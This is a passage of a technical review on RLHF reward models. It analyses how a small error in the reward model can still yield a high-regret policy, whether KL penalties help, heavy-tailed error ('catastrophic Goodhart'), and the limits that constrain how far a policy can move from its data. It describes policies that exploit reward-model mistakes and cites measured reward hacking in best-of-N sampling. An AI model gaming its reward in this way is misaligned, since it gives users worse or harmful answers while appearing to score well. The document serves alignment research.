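An error below the bound is sufficient for safety, but a larger error can also be safe. In the cleaning example with L = 0.1, Fluri and colleagues' bound permits an error of about 0.0007, while D is safe for any limit below 0.01. The bound is 14 times too strict here because it allows for a rare answer whose regret is exactly 0.1. A reward model could make such an answer optimal with a much smaller error than C requires. The bound is tight up to a factor of √2, so it is nearly exact in the least favourable environments, and no general formula of the same form could be much looser.

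The bound also does not depend on whether the rarest answer is good. Suppose the reference policy gave C with probability 0.50, B with 0.49 and A with 0.01, and the regret limit were 0.5. The smallest probability would still be 0.01, so the bound would permit an error of about 0.0035. But the data would contain many examples of the dangerous answer, so a reward model would need an expected error of almost 0.38 to make C optimal, more than 100 times what the bound permits. Fluri and colleagues give an exact condition for safety without a penalty, but it depends on the true reward, which developers do not know.

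With many prompts, the derivation itself can give a weaker requirement. Suppose each prompt is as common in training as in use, and each exchange consists of a single answer. An error on a rare prompt then matters little, because the prompt rarely comes up. The requirement can therefore use the smallest probability of an answer given its prompt, instead of the smallest probability of any prompt-answer pair. With 10 equally common prompts and 100 equally likely answers to each, that probability is 0.01 instead of 0.001, so the permitted error is ten times larger.

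Even so, the guarantee remains impractical for long answers. Almost all of the 10^470 strings are gibberish, and under equal coverage a reward model can make any one of them optimal with an expected error of at most about 10^−470. The bound of 10^−471 is therefore too strict by a factor of at most slightly more than ten, regardless of the number of prompts.

Requiring a small expected error can also be stricter than necessary. As the scores of 14, 13 and 10 showed, a reward model can rank every answer perfectly despite a large expected error. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a family of distances that ignore all differences that have no effect on how a reward function ranks policies. It proves that, for a given environment, a small distance is both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret, up to constant factors.

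They also compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. One of their distances had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for the distance proposed by Gleave and colleagues. Better measures can avoid false alarms about harmless differences in scores. But they require information about the reward on both common and rare state-action pairs, and a test on D provides little information about the rare ones.

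The calculation's most important limitation for language models is that it treats every string as unrelated to the others. It therefore allows for a reward model that scores one answer perfectly but gives an absurd score to the same answer with an extra comma. Neural networks usually generalise between similar inputs, so counting strings may greatly exaggerate how much a reward model has to learn.

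Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse a simple form of generalisation. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and answer, and that training only has to estimate the weights. With n comparisons, the estimation error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most proportional to

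√[(d + log(1/δ)) / n].

The number of possible answers does not appear in this formula. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound on the error, whether there are 1,000 possible answers or 10^470.

However, this error counts a mistake in a weight only to the extent that the comparisons reveal that weight. If one feature recorded whether an answer had a cat emoji in place of every space, and no comparison included such an answer, the feature's weight would remain unknown. The reward model could then score all such answers far too highly even though the estimation error was tiny. Zhu and colleagues prove that for any number of comparisons above one, there are problems in which the policy that maximises the learned reward has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1. In the same setting, a method that lowers the scores of answers poorly represented in the comparisons performs well.

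*The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a related result for an algorithm that learns the long-term value of actions from fixed data. Its guarantee depends on the concentrability coefficient and on the logarithm of the number of functions the learner can choose from, but not explicitly on the number of states. This logarithm can be manageable even for a large network. A model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each can represent at most 2^(112 billion) functions, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 8 × 10^10, far smaller than 10^470. But the concentrability coefficient can still be as large as 1/m if the policy is free to choose any string.

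## Why rare bad answers defeat a fixed error limit

A developer may have to settle for whatever accuracy the budget allows, and then ask whether the data are good enough. Fluri and colleagues therefore also fix the error limit ε and the regret limit L and ask which data distributions are unsafe. They prove that D is unsafe if some policy meets two conditions:

- its normalised regret is at least L, and
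- D gives a total probability below ε to everything the policy does, meaning all the prompt-answer pairs it might produce.

A reward model could match the true reward except on the pairs that the bad policy uses, and give each of those pairs the highest true reward found anywhere. The bad policy would then earn the top score at every step, so no other policy would have a higher learned return. Each changed score is off by at most the full range of the true reward, and the changed pairs have a total probability below ε, so the expected error is also below ε. This reward model therefore meets the error limit, even though a policy with a regret of at least L is optimal for it.

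Suppose a chatbot receives only dangerous requests. Refusals have a true reward of 1 and harmful answers have a true reward of 0. The error limit is 0.01, and harmful answers in one particular style make up 0.1% of the data. A reward model whose only mistake is giving this style a score of 1 has an expected error of 0.001, a tenth of the limit. It could even give the style a score of 10 and still meet the limit. With that score, the best policy for the reward model answers every request in the harmful style and has a regret of 1. If developers tested the reward model on 1,000 fresh answers from D, there would be a 37% chance that none was in this style, and the measured error would then be 0.

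Real chatbots receive mostly harmless requests. A policy that answers only the dangerous ones badly does not meet the second condition, because it also gives many good answers that are common in the data. The argument still works when each exchange is a single answer, because the good answers to other prompts already have the top score and the reward model only has to be wrong about the harmful ones. But the regret is smaller. If 5% of prompts are dangerous and all prompts have the same range of reward, the regret is at most 0.05, so this policy shows that D is unsafe only for regret limits up to 0.05. Showing that D is unsafe for a higher limit also requires rare bad answers to many ordinary prompts.

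### A ceiling on the permitted error

D can therefore be safe only if ε is at most the probability that D assigns to the least covered bad policy. In the cleaning example with a regret limit of 0.5, that policy always gives answer C, so ε can be at most 0.01, which matches the threshold found earlier.

Suppose that every prompt has a harmful answer that the reference policy gives with probability 10^−12, and that always giving these answers leads to a regret of at least L. D gives these answers a total probability of 10^−12, however many prompts there are, so ε can be at most 10^−12. Rounding the scores to ordinary 32-bit numbers would cause a larger error.

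The ceiling supports the claim that the error must be "infeasibly small" better than the bound of 10^−471 for 100-token answers does. That bound is only a sufficient condition, so it doesn't show that a tiny error is necessary. But if the error limit is above the ceiling, some reward model meets the limit and still leads to a bad policy. The ceiling also depends only on bad policies, whereas a rare but excellent answer can make the earlier bound stricter.

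Some harmful answers seem to be about this rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five safety-trained language models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

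To estimate even smaller probabilities, the researchers steered each model towards harmful answers, sampled from it, and then corrected for how much more likely the steering had made each answer. For a request asking how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimated that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer with probability 5 × 10^−12.

That number is uncertain, because the researchers could check their method against direct sampling only for much larger probabilities. It also comes from a model that had already been through safety training, unlike the reference policy in a first round of RLHF, so it is more relevant to later rounds, in which developers collect answers from an already trained chatbot. When a reference policy rarely gives harmful answers, its data contain few examples of them and the ceiling is lower.

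A slightly different request, for ways to belittle someone based on their gender, raised Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer to 0.0015. This figure covers all harmful answers, but a bad policy needs only one exact text for each prompt. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures the *branching factor*, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. Training models to follow instructions and human preferences can reduce it from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. If it stayed at 1.2 throughout, a typical 100-token answer would have a probability of about 10^−8, and a 200-token one about 10^−16. A harmful text that was unusual for the model would be even less probable.

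Developers would struggle to check how well their data cover rare bad answers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as computationally infeasible for probabilities between 10^−5 and 10^−9. At a probability of 10^−9, developers would have to sample a billion answers on average to see one bad one.

### Harmful answers in unusual styles

Fluri and colleagues illustrate this lack of coverage with harmful answers in unusual styles, such as the text with cat emojis instead of spaces. If there are N styles, at least one makes up no more than 1/N of the data. When N is large, the reward model can score harmful answers in that style highly, and its training error will barely increase.

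Whether a reward model makes this mistake depends on how it generalises from familiar styles. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) changed the style or wording of answer pairs from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, in ways that should not affect which answer is better. In the original mathematics pairs, the correct answer was always in a box and the incorrect one always followed a heading. Swapping the two formats reduced one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so it had often relied on the format.

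Style changes also affected safety judgements. One reward model with standard training chose the better answer in 84.6% of the original safety pairs and 75.3% of the altered ones. Style can therefore reverse the ranking of two answers, but policy optimisation searches for the highest score among all possible answers.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) could search for that highest score directly because it considered only one-token answers. Ten reward models each scored every token in their vocabularies, about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, as an answer to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. One model gave some of its highest scores to "LOVE", "felicity" and "wonder", and some of its lowest to slurs and words for violent crimes.

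They also found that reward models overvalue common tokens, which is some evidence against the idea that rare answers usually rank first. But the question was harmless, and single-token answers leave little room for unusual styles. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, a full search of two-token answers would require about 66 billion scores.

### When no data distribution is safe

Adding examples of a missing style to the data cannot restore the guarantee if there are too many styles. Fluri and colleagues prove that every data distribution is unsafe if there are at least 1/ε policies that each have a regret of at least L, and no two of them can give the same answer to the same prompt.

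The policies share no pairs, so the probabilities D assigns to them add up to at most 1. If there are N policies, at least one has a probability of at most 1/N, which is no more than ε. A reward model can give the highest true reward to everything that policy does and still have an expected error of at most ε.

A hundred harmful styles are enough to defeat an error limit of 0.01. Even if the developers gave each style 1% of the data, leaving no room for refusals, the reward model could overrate any one style with an expected error of 0.01. With 50 styles, they could give each one more than 1%, but more than half of the data would then be harmful answers.

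Fluri and colleagues argue that these conditions are not that uncommon, because a chatbot can have a separate bad policy for each style. Unicode, the standard for digital text, contains more than 3,000 emoji, and replacing every space in an answer with one of them gives a different style for each emoji. Even an error limit of 10^−12 does not rule out these conditions, because an answer with 40 places where either of two wordings would do has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, versions.

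The policies must also differ on harmless prompts. Two chatbots that answer dangerous requests in different languages still share a prompt-answer pair if they give the same answer to "What is 2 + 2?" Giving each policy its own style or wording on every prompt easily avoids this.

The regret condition is more restrictive. To reach a regret of 0.5 when only 5% of prompts are dangerous, the policies must also give bad answers to many ordinary prompts. A language model can produce more than enough bad answers, so the conditions can hold even for a high regret limit. But the resulting chatbots would be bad at nearly everything, and a brief test before release would expose them. A chatbot that fails only on rare dangerous requests is more worrying, and the result covers it only if the regret limit is low.

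*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) makes a similar counting argument using a tree in which each path from the root is a separate policy. With 50,000 possible tokens at each of 100 steps, there are 50,000^100 paths. No data distribution can cover them all well. For at least one path, the concentrability coefficient, which measures how poorly the data cover a policy, is at least 50,000^100.

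The same review explains that if an algorithm estimates each option's value from noisy samples and chooses the highest estimate, it may by chance pick a bad option that it has sampled only a few times. For example, if people judged 1,000 harmful styles once each and made a mistake 1% of the time, about 10 would appear good. A reward model that learned about each style separately could then rank one of them first without unusual bad luck.

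However, reward models do not normally learn about each style separately. If a reward model gave an answer the same score in every style, a few harmful examples in plain English would be enough to correct its scores for all styles. The counting argument would then fail, because a model that overrated an answer in one style would overrate it in every style, including the common ones.

Wu and colleagues trained reward models with a penalty for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently. The penalty reduced the drop in accuracy on altered pairs from 15.3 to 7.9 percentage points for ordinary chat and from 9.2 to 5.8 for safety. However, accuracy on the original safety pairs fell from 84.6% to 78.9%.

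### The exact set of safe distributions

Fluri and colleagues describe exactly which distributions are safe when there is no penalty such as the KL term. Each environment and regret limit has a list of linear inequalities, and a distribution D is safe if and only if it satisfies all of them.

In the cleaning example, the true rewards of A, B and C are 4, 3 and 0, and D gives the answers probabilities p_A, p_B and p_C. As before, a regret of 0.5 requires a reward model that scores C at least as high as A and B. With that regret limit, D is therefore safe exactly when every such model exceeds the error limit.

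A reward model can put C first by raising its score, lowering the scores of A and B, or both. Suppose it raises C to some level and lowers any better answer to the same level. The average error then changes along straight lines as the level moves between the true rewards, so the smallest error always occurs at a level of 4, 3 or 0:

| Change to the scores | Average error before dividing by the range |
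|---|---|
| Raise C to 4 | 4p_C |
| Raise C to 3 and lower A to 3 | 3p_C + p_A |
| Lower A and B to 0 | 4p_A + 3p_B |

The range of the true reward is 4, so D is safe if and only if all three quantities are greater than 4ε. The first inequality reduces to p_C > ε, which is the same ceiling as before. With the original probabilities, the other two hold easily whenever the first one does.

The other two inequalities matter when good answers are rare. Suppose the error limit is 0.1 and the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.02, 0.87 and 0.11. The bad answer, C, makes up more than 10% of the data, so the first inequality holds. But the second fails, because 3 × 0.11 + 0.02 is 0.35, which is below the required 0.4. A reward model can score all three answers equally by lowering A to 3 and raising C to 3, and its expected error is only 0.0875. The third inequality fails if almost all of the data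 consist of answer C, because the reward model can then underrate both better answers with little expected error. So adding harmful examples helps only if the data still include enough good ones.

The three probabilities add up to 1, so each possible D corresponds to a point in a triangle. Each inequality cuts off part of the triangle along a straight line, and the safe distributions are the points that remain, so any mixture of two safe distributions is also safe.

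The calculation resembles a problem in computer security. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020) considers an attacker who changes the rewards in an environment to make a chosen policy optimal. Finding the smallest such change is a tractable optimisation problem with linear constraints, and it always has a solution. An error-regret mismatch needs no attacker. Here, changing an answer's score adds error in proportion to that answer's probability under D, so changes to rare answers add little error.

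Chatbot developers cannot write down these inequalities, because the numbers in them come from the true reward. If they knew the true reward, they could train the policy on it directly instead of using a reward model. The true reward also determines which policies are bad. If the regret limit were 0.2 instead of 0.5, the policy that always gives B would count as bad, and safety would also require both p_A and p_B to be greater than 4ε.

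Fluri and colleagues give an algorithm for computing the inequalities, but they expect it to be useful only for theory and small examples. Even with 1,000 prompts and 10 possible answers to each, there are 10^1000 policies that always give the same answer to the same prompt. Showing that D is unsafe can be much easier, since it takes only one policy known to be bad and an estimate of how rarely its answers appear in the data.

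## Whether a KL penalty removes the problem

Most of the failures described so far involve a policy that only maximises the learned reward. RLHF also penalises the policy for moving away from the reference policy. If the data come from the reference policy, an answer that is rare in the data is also one that the reference policy rarely gives. When a reward model's mistake is hard to detect because the answer is rare, the policy therefore incurs a larger penalty for exploiting it.

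Whether this protects the policy depends on how quickly the price rises as an answer becomes rarer.

### The penalised optimum

For a single prompt, let Z be the sum of π_ref(a) × exp(R̂(a) / λ) over all answers. The solution that Rafailov and colleagues state is then

π\*(a) = π_ref(a) × exp(R̂(a) / λ) / Z.

Rearranging gives R̂(a) = λ ln[π\*(a) / π_ref(a)] + λ ln Z. If we put this into the objective, the average score minus λ × KL(π ‖ π_ref), the reference probabilities cancel and leave

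λ ln Z − λ × KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is 0 if π equals π\* and negative otherwise, so π\* is the only optimum. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that the solution has the same form if developers cap the KL divergence instead of penalizing it. The cap then determines λ.

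For any two answers, the formula implies

π\*(a) / π\*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] × exp{[R̂(a) − R̂(b)] / λ}.

If the learned reward scores one answer 2.3λ higher than another, the odds of the first over the second are ten times what they were under the reference policy. At 4.6λ, they are a hundred times as high. The penalty therefore determines how much higher an answer must score to become likely, but it doesn't rule out any answer that the reference policy could give.

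In the cleaning example, the spiked reward model gives the dangerous answer C a score of 5, one point above the best answer. Without a penalty, the policy always gives C. With one, the result depends on λ:

| λ | Probability of answer C | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

At λ = 1 the penalty works fairly well. The trained policy has lower regret than the reference policy's 0.13, but it recommends mixing bleach with ammonia almost four times as often. At λ = 0.1 the penalty makes almost no difference.

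Developers can't just choose a very large λ, because the penalty also limits improvements. With λ = 10, even a perfect reward model would raise the average true reward only from 3.47 to 3.51. The effect of a given λ also depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling both λ and the scores leaves the policy unchanged.

### What can be proved with a penalty

Fluri and colleagues prove that, for penalised training, there is an error limit above 0 that guarantees a trained policy with lower regret than the reference policy. The result holds if D gives every prompt-answer pair a probability above 0, the penalty is lowest at the reference policy, and the reference policy does not already maximise the true reward minus the penalty.

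This guarantee is weaker than the corresponding one without a penalty, which covers any regret limit above 0. It must be weaker because a strong penalty can keep the policy close to the reference policy even when the reward model is perfect.

The theorem guarantees that a small enough error limit exists, but doesn't give its size. We can calculate it in the cleaning example. Overrating C lowers the trained policy to the reference policy's average of 3.47 with the least error. Without a penalty, a score of 4 for C is enough, which takes an expected error of 0.01. With λ = 1, the score must be about 5.65 and the error is 0.014. With λ = 0.1, the score must be 4.20 and the error is 0.0105. The penalty therefore raises the error limit by about 40% with λ = 1 and 5% with λ = 0.1.

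A second theorem is negative. Take a policy that always gives the same answer to the same prompt and has the worst possible regret, 1. Without a penalty, D is unsafe if it gives everything this policy does a total probability below ε. With a penalty, Fluri and colleagues show that D is unsafe if that probability is at most

ε / (1 + c),

where c is a finite number that depends on the environment, the bad policy, the regret limit, the penalty and its weight. The reward model now has to overrate the bad policy by enough to pay the penalty as well. This larger mistake fits within the same error limit only if the bad policy's answers are rarer in the data.

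This does not yet settle the question for RLHF, because c depends on the penalty, and the KL penalty depends on the reference policy. If the data also come from the reference policy, making a bad answer rarer under that policy shrinks its share of the data but can also increase c. The threshold could in principle fall as fast as the answer's probability.

Fluri and colleagues therefore prove a separate result for RLHF with a KL penalty. They assume that the reference policy gives every answer a probability above 0 and that the data consist of answers drawn from it. They also assume that each prompt has at least one bad answer, meaning one that would lead to a regret above the limit L on that prompt if the policy always gave it. If L is 0.5, answer C in the cleaning example is bad and B is not. If the reference policy makes these bad answers rare enough, the data distribution is unsafe, meaning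 that a reward model can predict people's choices to within the error limit and still lead to a penalised policy with a regret of L or more.

The result holds for any mix of prompts, so collecting data on different prompts would not restore the guarantee. It measures error by how well the reward model predicts which of two answers people prefer, which suits RLHF, rather than by the gap between absolute scores. Fluri and colleagues expect the result's conditions to hold for real language models, which concentrate most of their probability on a tiny fraction of possible answers.

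The penalised optimum shows why rarity helps the mistake more than it helps the penalty. Suppose a bad answer has reference probability p and all other answers have equal scores. To reach a probability q after training, the bad answer needs a lead of

λ × {ln[(1 − p) / p] + ln[q / (1 − q)]}.

As p falls, this lead grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, while the answer's share of the data falls in proportion to p. For example, a bad answer that is a thousand times rarer needs an extra lead of 6.9λ but appears in a thousandth as many comparisons.

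### An answer with a one-in-a-million chance

Suppose, in an example not taken from Fluri and colleagues, that a bad answer has a reference probability of 10^−6, λ is 0.1, and the reward model scores all other answers equally. For the trained policy to give the bad answer 90% of the time, its odds must rise from about one in a million to nine to one, a factor of about nine million. The natural logarithm of nine million is 16.0, and multiplying by λ gives 1.6, so the reward model must score the bad answer about 1.6 points above the others.

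The trained policy's KL divergence is then about 12.1, which gives a penalty of 1.21 points. The extra learned reward is 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44 points, so the move raises the penalized objective by about 0.23 points.

If each training pair consists of two independent answers from the reference policy, the bad answer appears in about two pairs per million. A dataset with a million pairs for this one prompt would have a 14% chance of not containing it. The InstructGPT labellers ranked at most nine answers to a prompt, so they would almost certainly not have seen the bad answer.

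A test of the reward model would also miss the problem. With a lead of 1.6, the reward model predicts that people prefer the bad answer to any other 83% of the time. Even if people never prefer it, the average error in the predicted probabilities is less than two in a million. A larger lead would hardly increase this average, because a predicted probability can't be wrong by more than 1.

The required lead grows slowly as answers become rarer. It rises from 1.6 to about 3.0 at a probability of 10^−12, which is roughly the level that Angell and colleagues estimated for one harmful request to Phi-4.

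A lead of 1.6 for one answer over another would be ordinary for some reward models. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) scored answers to mathematics problems with six open reward models, and the standard deviation of incorrect answers' scores ranged from about 1.1 to 8.6. This doesn't mean a reward model would make this particular mistake. Developers whose reward models give more varied scores can also use a larger λ.

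A larger λ helps. At λ = 1, the one-in-a-million answer would need a lead of 16 points, which amounts to predicting that people prefer it by about nine million to one. But a lead of 1.6 would then raise the odds of a common, good answer only fivefold.

The calculation also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum. In practice, an algorithm reinforces answers that the policy has sampled, and a run that samples a few thousand answers to a prompt will probably never sample one with a probability of 10^−6. Training could still reach that answer gradually if the reward model also overrated similar but more common answers and reinforcing those made the rare one more likely.

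### Heavy-tailed and light-tailed error

How much the penalty protects depends on how high the learned scores can go and how rare the highest ones are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study this by splitting the learned reward U into the true utility V and an error X:

U = V + X.

They ask what happens when the error has a heavy tail. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. Formally, e^(tx) × P(X > x) goes to infinity for every t above 0. Stock market returns are a familiar example, since one extreme day can outweigh years of ordinary ones. Other distributions, such as the normal distribution, are light-tailed.

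If the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average learned reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high threshold t and let the policy behave almost exactly like the reference policy, except that it gives answers scoring above t with probability 10/t. These answers alone contribute at least 10 points to the average. The policy's KL divergence is approximately

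(10/t) × ln[(10/t) / P(U > t)].

The table gives the KL divergence, in nats (units based on the natural logarithm), for three possible tails. The numbers are illustrative and follow from the formula.

| Probability of a score above t | KL divergence for t = 1,000 | KL divergence for t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ (heavy) | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
| e^(−t) (light) | 9.9 | 10 |
| Normal with standard deviation 1 (light) | about 5,000 | about 5,000,000 |

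With the heavy tail, the policy can gain the same 10 points with almost no KL divergence by making its bonus answers rarer and more extreme. For light tails, Kwa and colleagues prove that a limit on the KL divergence also limits the average learned reward, and that the gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does.

Kwa and colleagues extend the heavy-tailed result to language models, which write an answer one token at a time and receive a reward for the finished text. If the extreme scores come from error and the true utility is light-tailed, the learned reward can grow without limit while the true utility ends up no higher than the reference policy's. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

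The formula for the penalised optimum also fails when the reward is heavy-tailed, because the sum Z is infinite at every λ. There is no best policy, since a policy can always gain by producing answers with more extreme scores. Strictly speaking, this can't happen to a language model with a maximum answer length, because a finite set of answers has a highest score. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat a reward as heavy-tailed in practice if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well. They note that a bounded reward function prevents the problem, although clipping the scores can distort what the policy learns.

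Their positive result requires the error to be light-tailed and independent of the true utility. If the utility has no upper limit, it then grows without limit as the penalty weakens. The penalised optimum makes this plausible. It multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(U / λ), which equals exp(V / λ) × exp(X / λ). If V and X are independent, the two factors don't interfere, and the utility rises exactly as it would if the policy were trained on V alone. (For small λ, this reasoning needs tails thinner than exponential ones.)

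Suppose V and X are normal, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. At λ = 0.5, the average learned reward rises by 10 points. Eight of these points are error, and the other two are a real improvement. Halving λ would double both the error and the improvement.

Kwa and colleagues also consider a policy that draws at random from all answers whose learned reward is above some threshold. Raising the threshold has much the same effects as weakening the KL penalty. Under slightly stronger assumptions, heavy-tailed error leaves the true utility where it started, while light-tailed and independent error lets it grow. This method therefore fails when the error is heavy-tailed, as the KL penalty does.

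The positive result depends heavily on the error being independent of V. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. For mediocre answers, those with V between −1 and 1, the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2. All other answers have no error. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, so the reward model looks unbiased. Yet almost every answer with a learned reward above 6 is a mediocre one that the reward model overrates, because V exceeds 6 for only about one answer in a billion. The average utility of the selected answers can't rise much above 1, however high the reward threshold.

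### Scores from real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B, had heavy tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and they used Starling to score 16,000 short outputs from the chatbot Llama 7B-chat.

The Pythia model's scores for random tokens looked roughly normal, and so did Starling's scores for the chatbot's outputs. An outlier made Starling's scores for random tokens harder to classify, but a chatbot is a much more realistic reference policy than a random token generator.

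Random samples provide little information about the extreme tail, so the researchers also ran a search algorithm that changes tokens to raise the score. The natural logarithm of the best sequence's probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that gave this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, but its average score would be only 0.026 higher than Llama's. With the same divergence, a policy could instead give only answers that score in the top one in 630,000 of Llama's answers.

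The search result is good evidence that a KL penalty protects against gibberish. The reported gain implies a lead of about 2.6 points, but the sequence would need a lead of about 134 points to reach 90% probability at λ = 0.1, according to the formula for the penalised optimum.

It is much weaker evidence about fluent harmful answers, which can be too rare to appear in the data but still millions of times more likely than gibberish. With a lead of 2.6 points and λ = 0.1, the penalised optimum would give an answer a probability of at least one half if its reference probability was above about 5 × 10^−12. An answer with a probability of 10^−6 had only a 1.6% chance of appearing in the 16,000 sampled outputs.

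Light tails don't rule out such an answer either. If scores are normal with a standard deviation of 0.34, one answer in a million scores at least 1.6 points above the average, which is roughly the lead in the earlier example. The heavy-tailed results describe policies that obtain a huge learned reward with almost no divergence. The RLHF theorem of Fluri and colleagues requires only that a bad answer be rare enough, not that the reward be huge or the divergence small.

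These tests date from 2024 and covered two fairly small reward models. Later measurements mostly agree that scores have light tails on ordinary prompts:

- Zhang and colleagues report that this is often the case for widely used open reward models.
- *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined scores from a newer model, Skywork-Reward-V2, on competition mathematics. In nine further examples, the top 20% of the scores followed a normal tail closely, although the rest of the distribution was skewed and had several peaks.
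- *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) scored 8,192 answers to each of its test prompts and found that the scores for a prompt need not be normal. But a distribution can depart from the normal curve without having a heavy tail.
- Yano and colleagues had 10,000 answers to each problem. For correct answers scored by the reward model RAMO, a normal curve passed a test of fit on 47% of problems. Allowing heavier tails raised this only to 53%, while allowing skew raised it to 74%.

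Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of heavy tails by creating them artificially. They trained a small language model with a KL penalty and raised the reward model's scores to a high power, which keeps the ranking of answers but stretches the extremes. They used a stronger reward model, which played no part in the training, to stand in for the true reward. As the policy moved away from the reference policy, the stronger model's scores first rose and then collapsed, while the scores used in training generally kept rising. In another experiment, training that exploited weaknesses in a reward model produced heavier tails even though the scores were not transformed. Light tails on ordinary answers may therefore not last once optimisation begins.

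The independence assumption looks less likely to hold than the light-tails assumption. Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate independence, and they suggest that this is why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw the true reward fall during optimisation.

Measurements by Yano and colleagues support this doubt. Correct answers had higher average scores than incorrect ones in every setting they tabulated, but the scores of incorrect answers usually varied more. Both were true in 71% of the cases they examined. When both hold, many of the very highest scores can belong to incorrect answers even though the reward model is right on average.

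They studied best-of-N sampling, in which a system generates N answers and returns the one with the highest score. With one of the Skywork models, accuracy over all problems rose from 33% with 32 answers to 39% with 8,192. On the problems where they identified reward hacking, accuracy fell from 16% to 5%. They identified these problems because more sampling made the results worse, so the fall shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

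Best-of-N sampling has no KL penalty, but the penalised optimum suggests a similar danger. If the scores of correct and incorrect answers are both normal, penalised training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by

exp[(difference in means) / λ − (difference in variances) / (2λ²)],

where the first difference is correct minus incorrect and the second is incorrect minus correct. When λ is large, the means matter most and training helps. As λ shrinks, the variances take over and training favours incorrect answers. For RAMO's scores on one set of mathematics problems, the difference in means was 1.9 and the difference in variances was 3.2. The formula then gives a 1.7-fold improvement in the odds at λ = 2 and a 13-fold deterioration at λ = 0.5.

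This calculation is only a rough guide, because a normal curve fits RAMO's scores for incorrect answers poorly. The scores are skewed towards low values, so their upper tail is probably thinner than the formula assumes. Reward hacking was also particularly common with RAMO. But even without a heavy tail, and even when the reward model is right on average, weakening the penalty can turn an improvement into a loss. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

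## Guarantees that limit how far the policy moves

The error limit for 100-token answers is about 10^−471 because it has to cover policies that put all their probability on the rarest string. A policy that must stay close to the data cannot do this, so the guarantee can hold with a much less accurate reward model.

Suppose the trained policy π never makes an answer more than B times as likely as the data distribution D does. Each of the reward model's errors then counts at most B times as much under π as it did under D, so

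average error under π ≤ B × ε.

The spiked reward model in the cleaning example reaches this limit exactly. A policy that always gives answer C makes it 100 times as likely, and the reward model's average error rises from 0.0125 to 1.25. The inequality does not include the number of possible answers or the smallest probability in D.

A limit on B can make a bad reward model fairly harmless. With B = 2, no answer may become more than twice as likely as under D, so the best policy for the spiked model gives C 2% of the time and A the other 98%. Its regret is 0.02, compared with 0.13 for the reference policy. With B = 16, the best policy for the same reward model gives C 16% of the time and has a regret of 0.16, which is worse than not training.

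The inequality also limits how much worse the trained policy π can be than the reference policy. If D consists of the reference policy's answers, the reward model's estimate of the return is off by at most ε for the reference policy and at most B × ε for π. If π's learned return is at least as high as the reference policy's, its true return can be lower by at most (B + 1) × ε, as a share of the reward range.

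### Best-of-16 and clipped rewards

Suppose developers want the average error under the trained policy to be at most 0.01. The error limits below follow from the inequality by arithmetic and are not published results.

In best-of-16 sampling, the system draws 16 answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. It can return a particular answer only if that answer is among the 16, which happens with probability at most 16p if the reference policy gives the answer probability p. So B is 16, and ε must be at most 0.01 / 16, or about 0.0006. If rewards run from 0 to 10, the average error can be at most about 0.006 points.

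With a KL penalty, B depends on the range of the scores. If all scores lie between 0 and 1 and λ is 0.1, the factor exp(R̂ / λ) in the penalised optimum is at most e^10, and the sum Z in its denominator is at least 1. B is therefore at most e^10, or about 22,000, which gives an error limit of about 5 × 10^−7. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) gives the general form of this bound. If scores lie between −M and M, no answer becomes more than e^(2M/λ) times as likely.

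| Procedure | Largest possible B | Error limit for a tolerance of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 4 | 0.0025 |
| Best-of-16 | 16 | 0.0006 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 1,000 | 0.00001 |
| KL penalty, scores from 0 to 1, λ = 1 | 2.7 | 0.004 |
| KL penalty, scores from 0 to 1, λ = 0.2 | 148 | 0.00007 |
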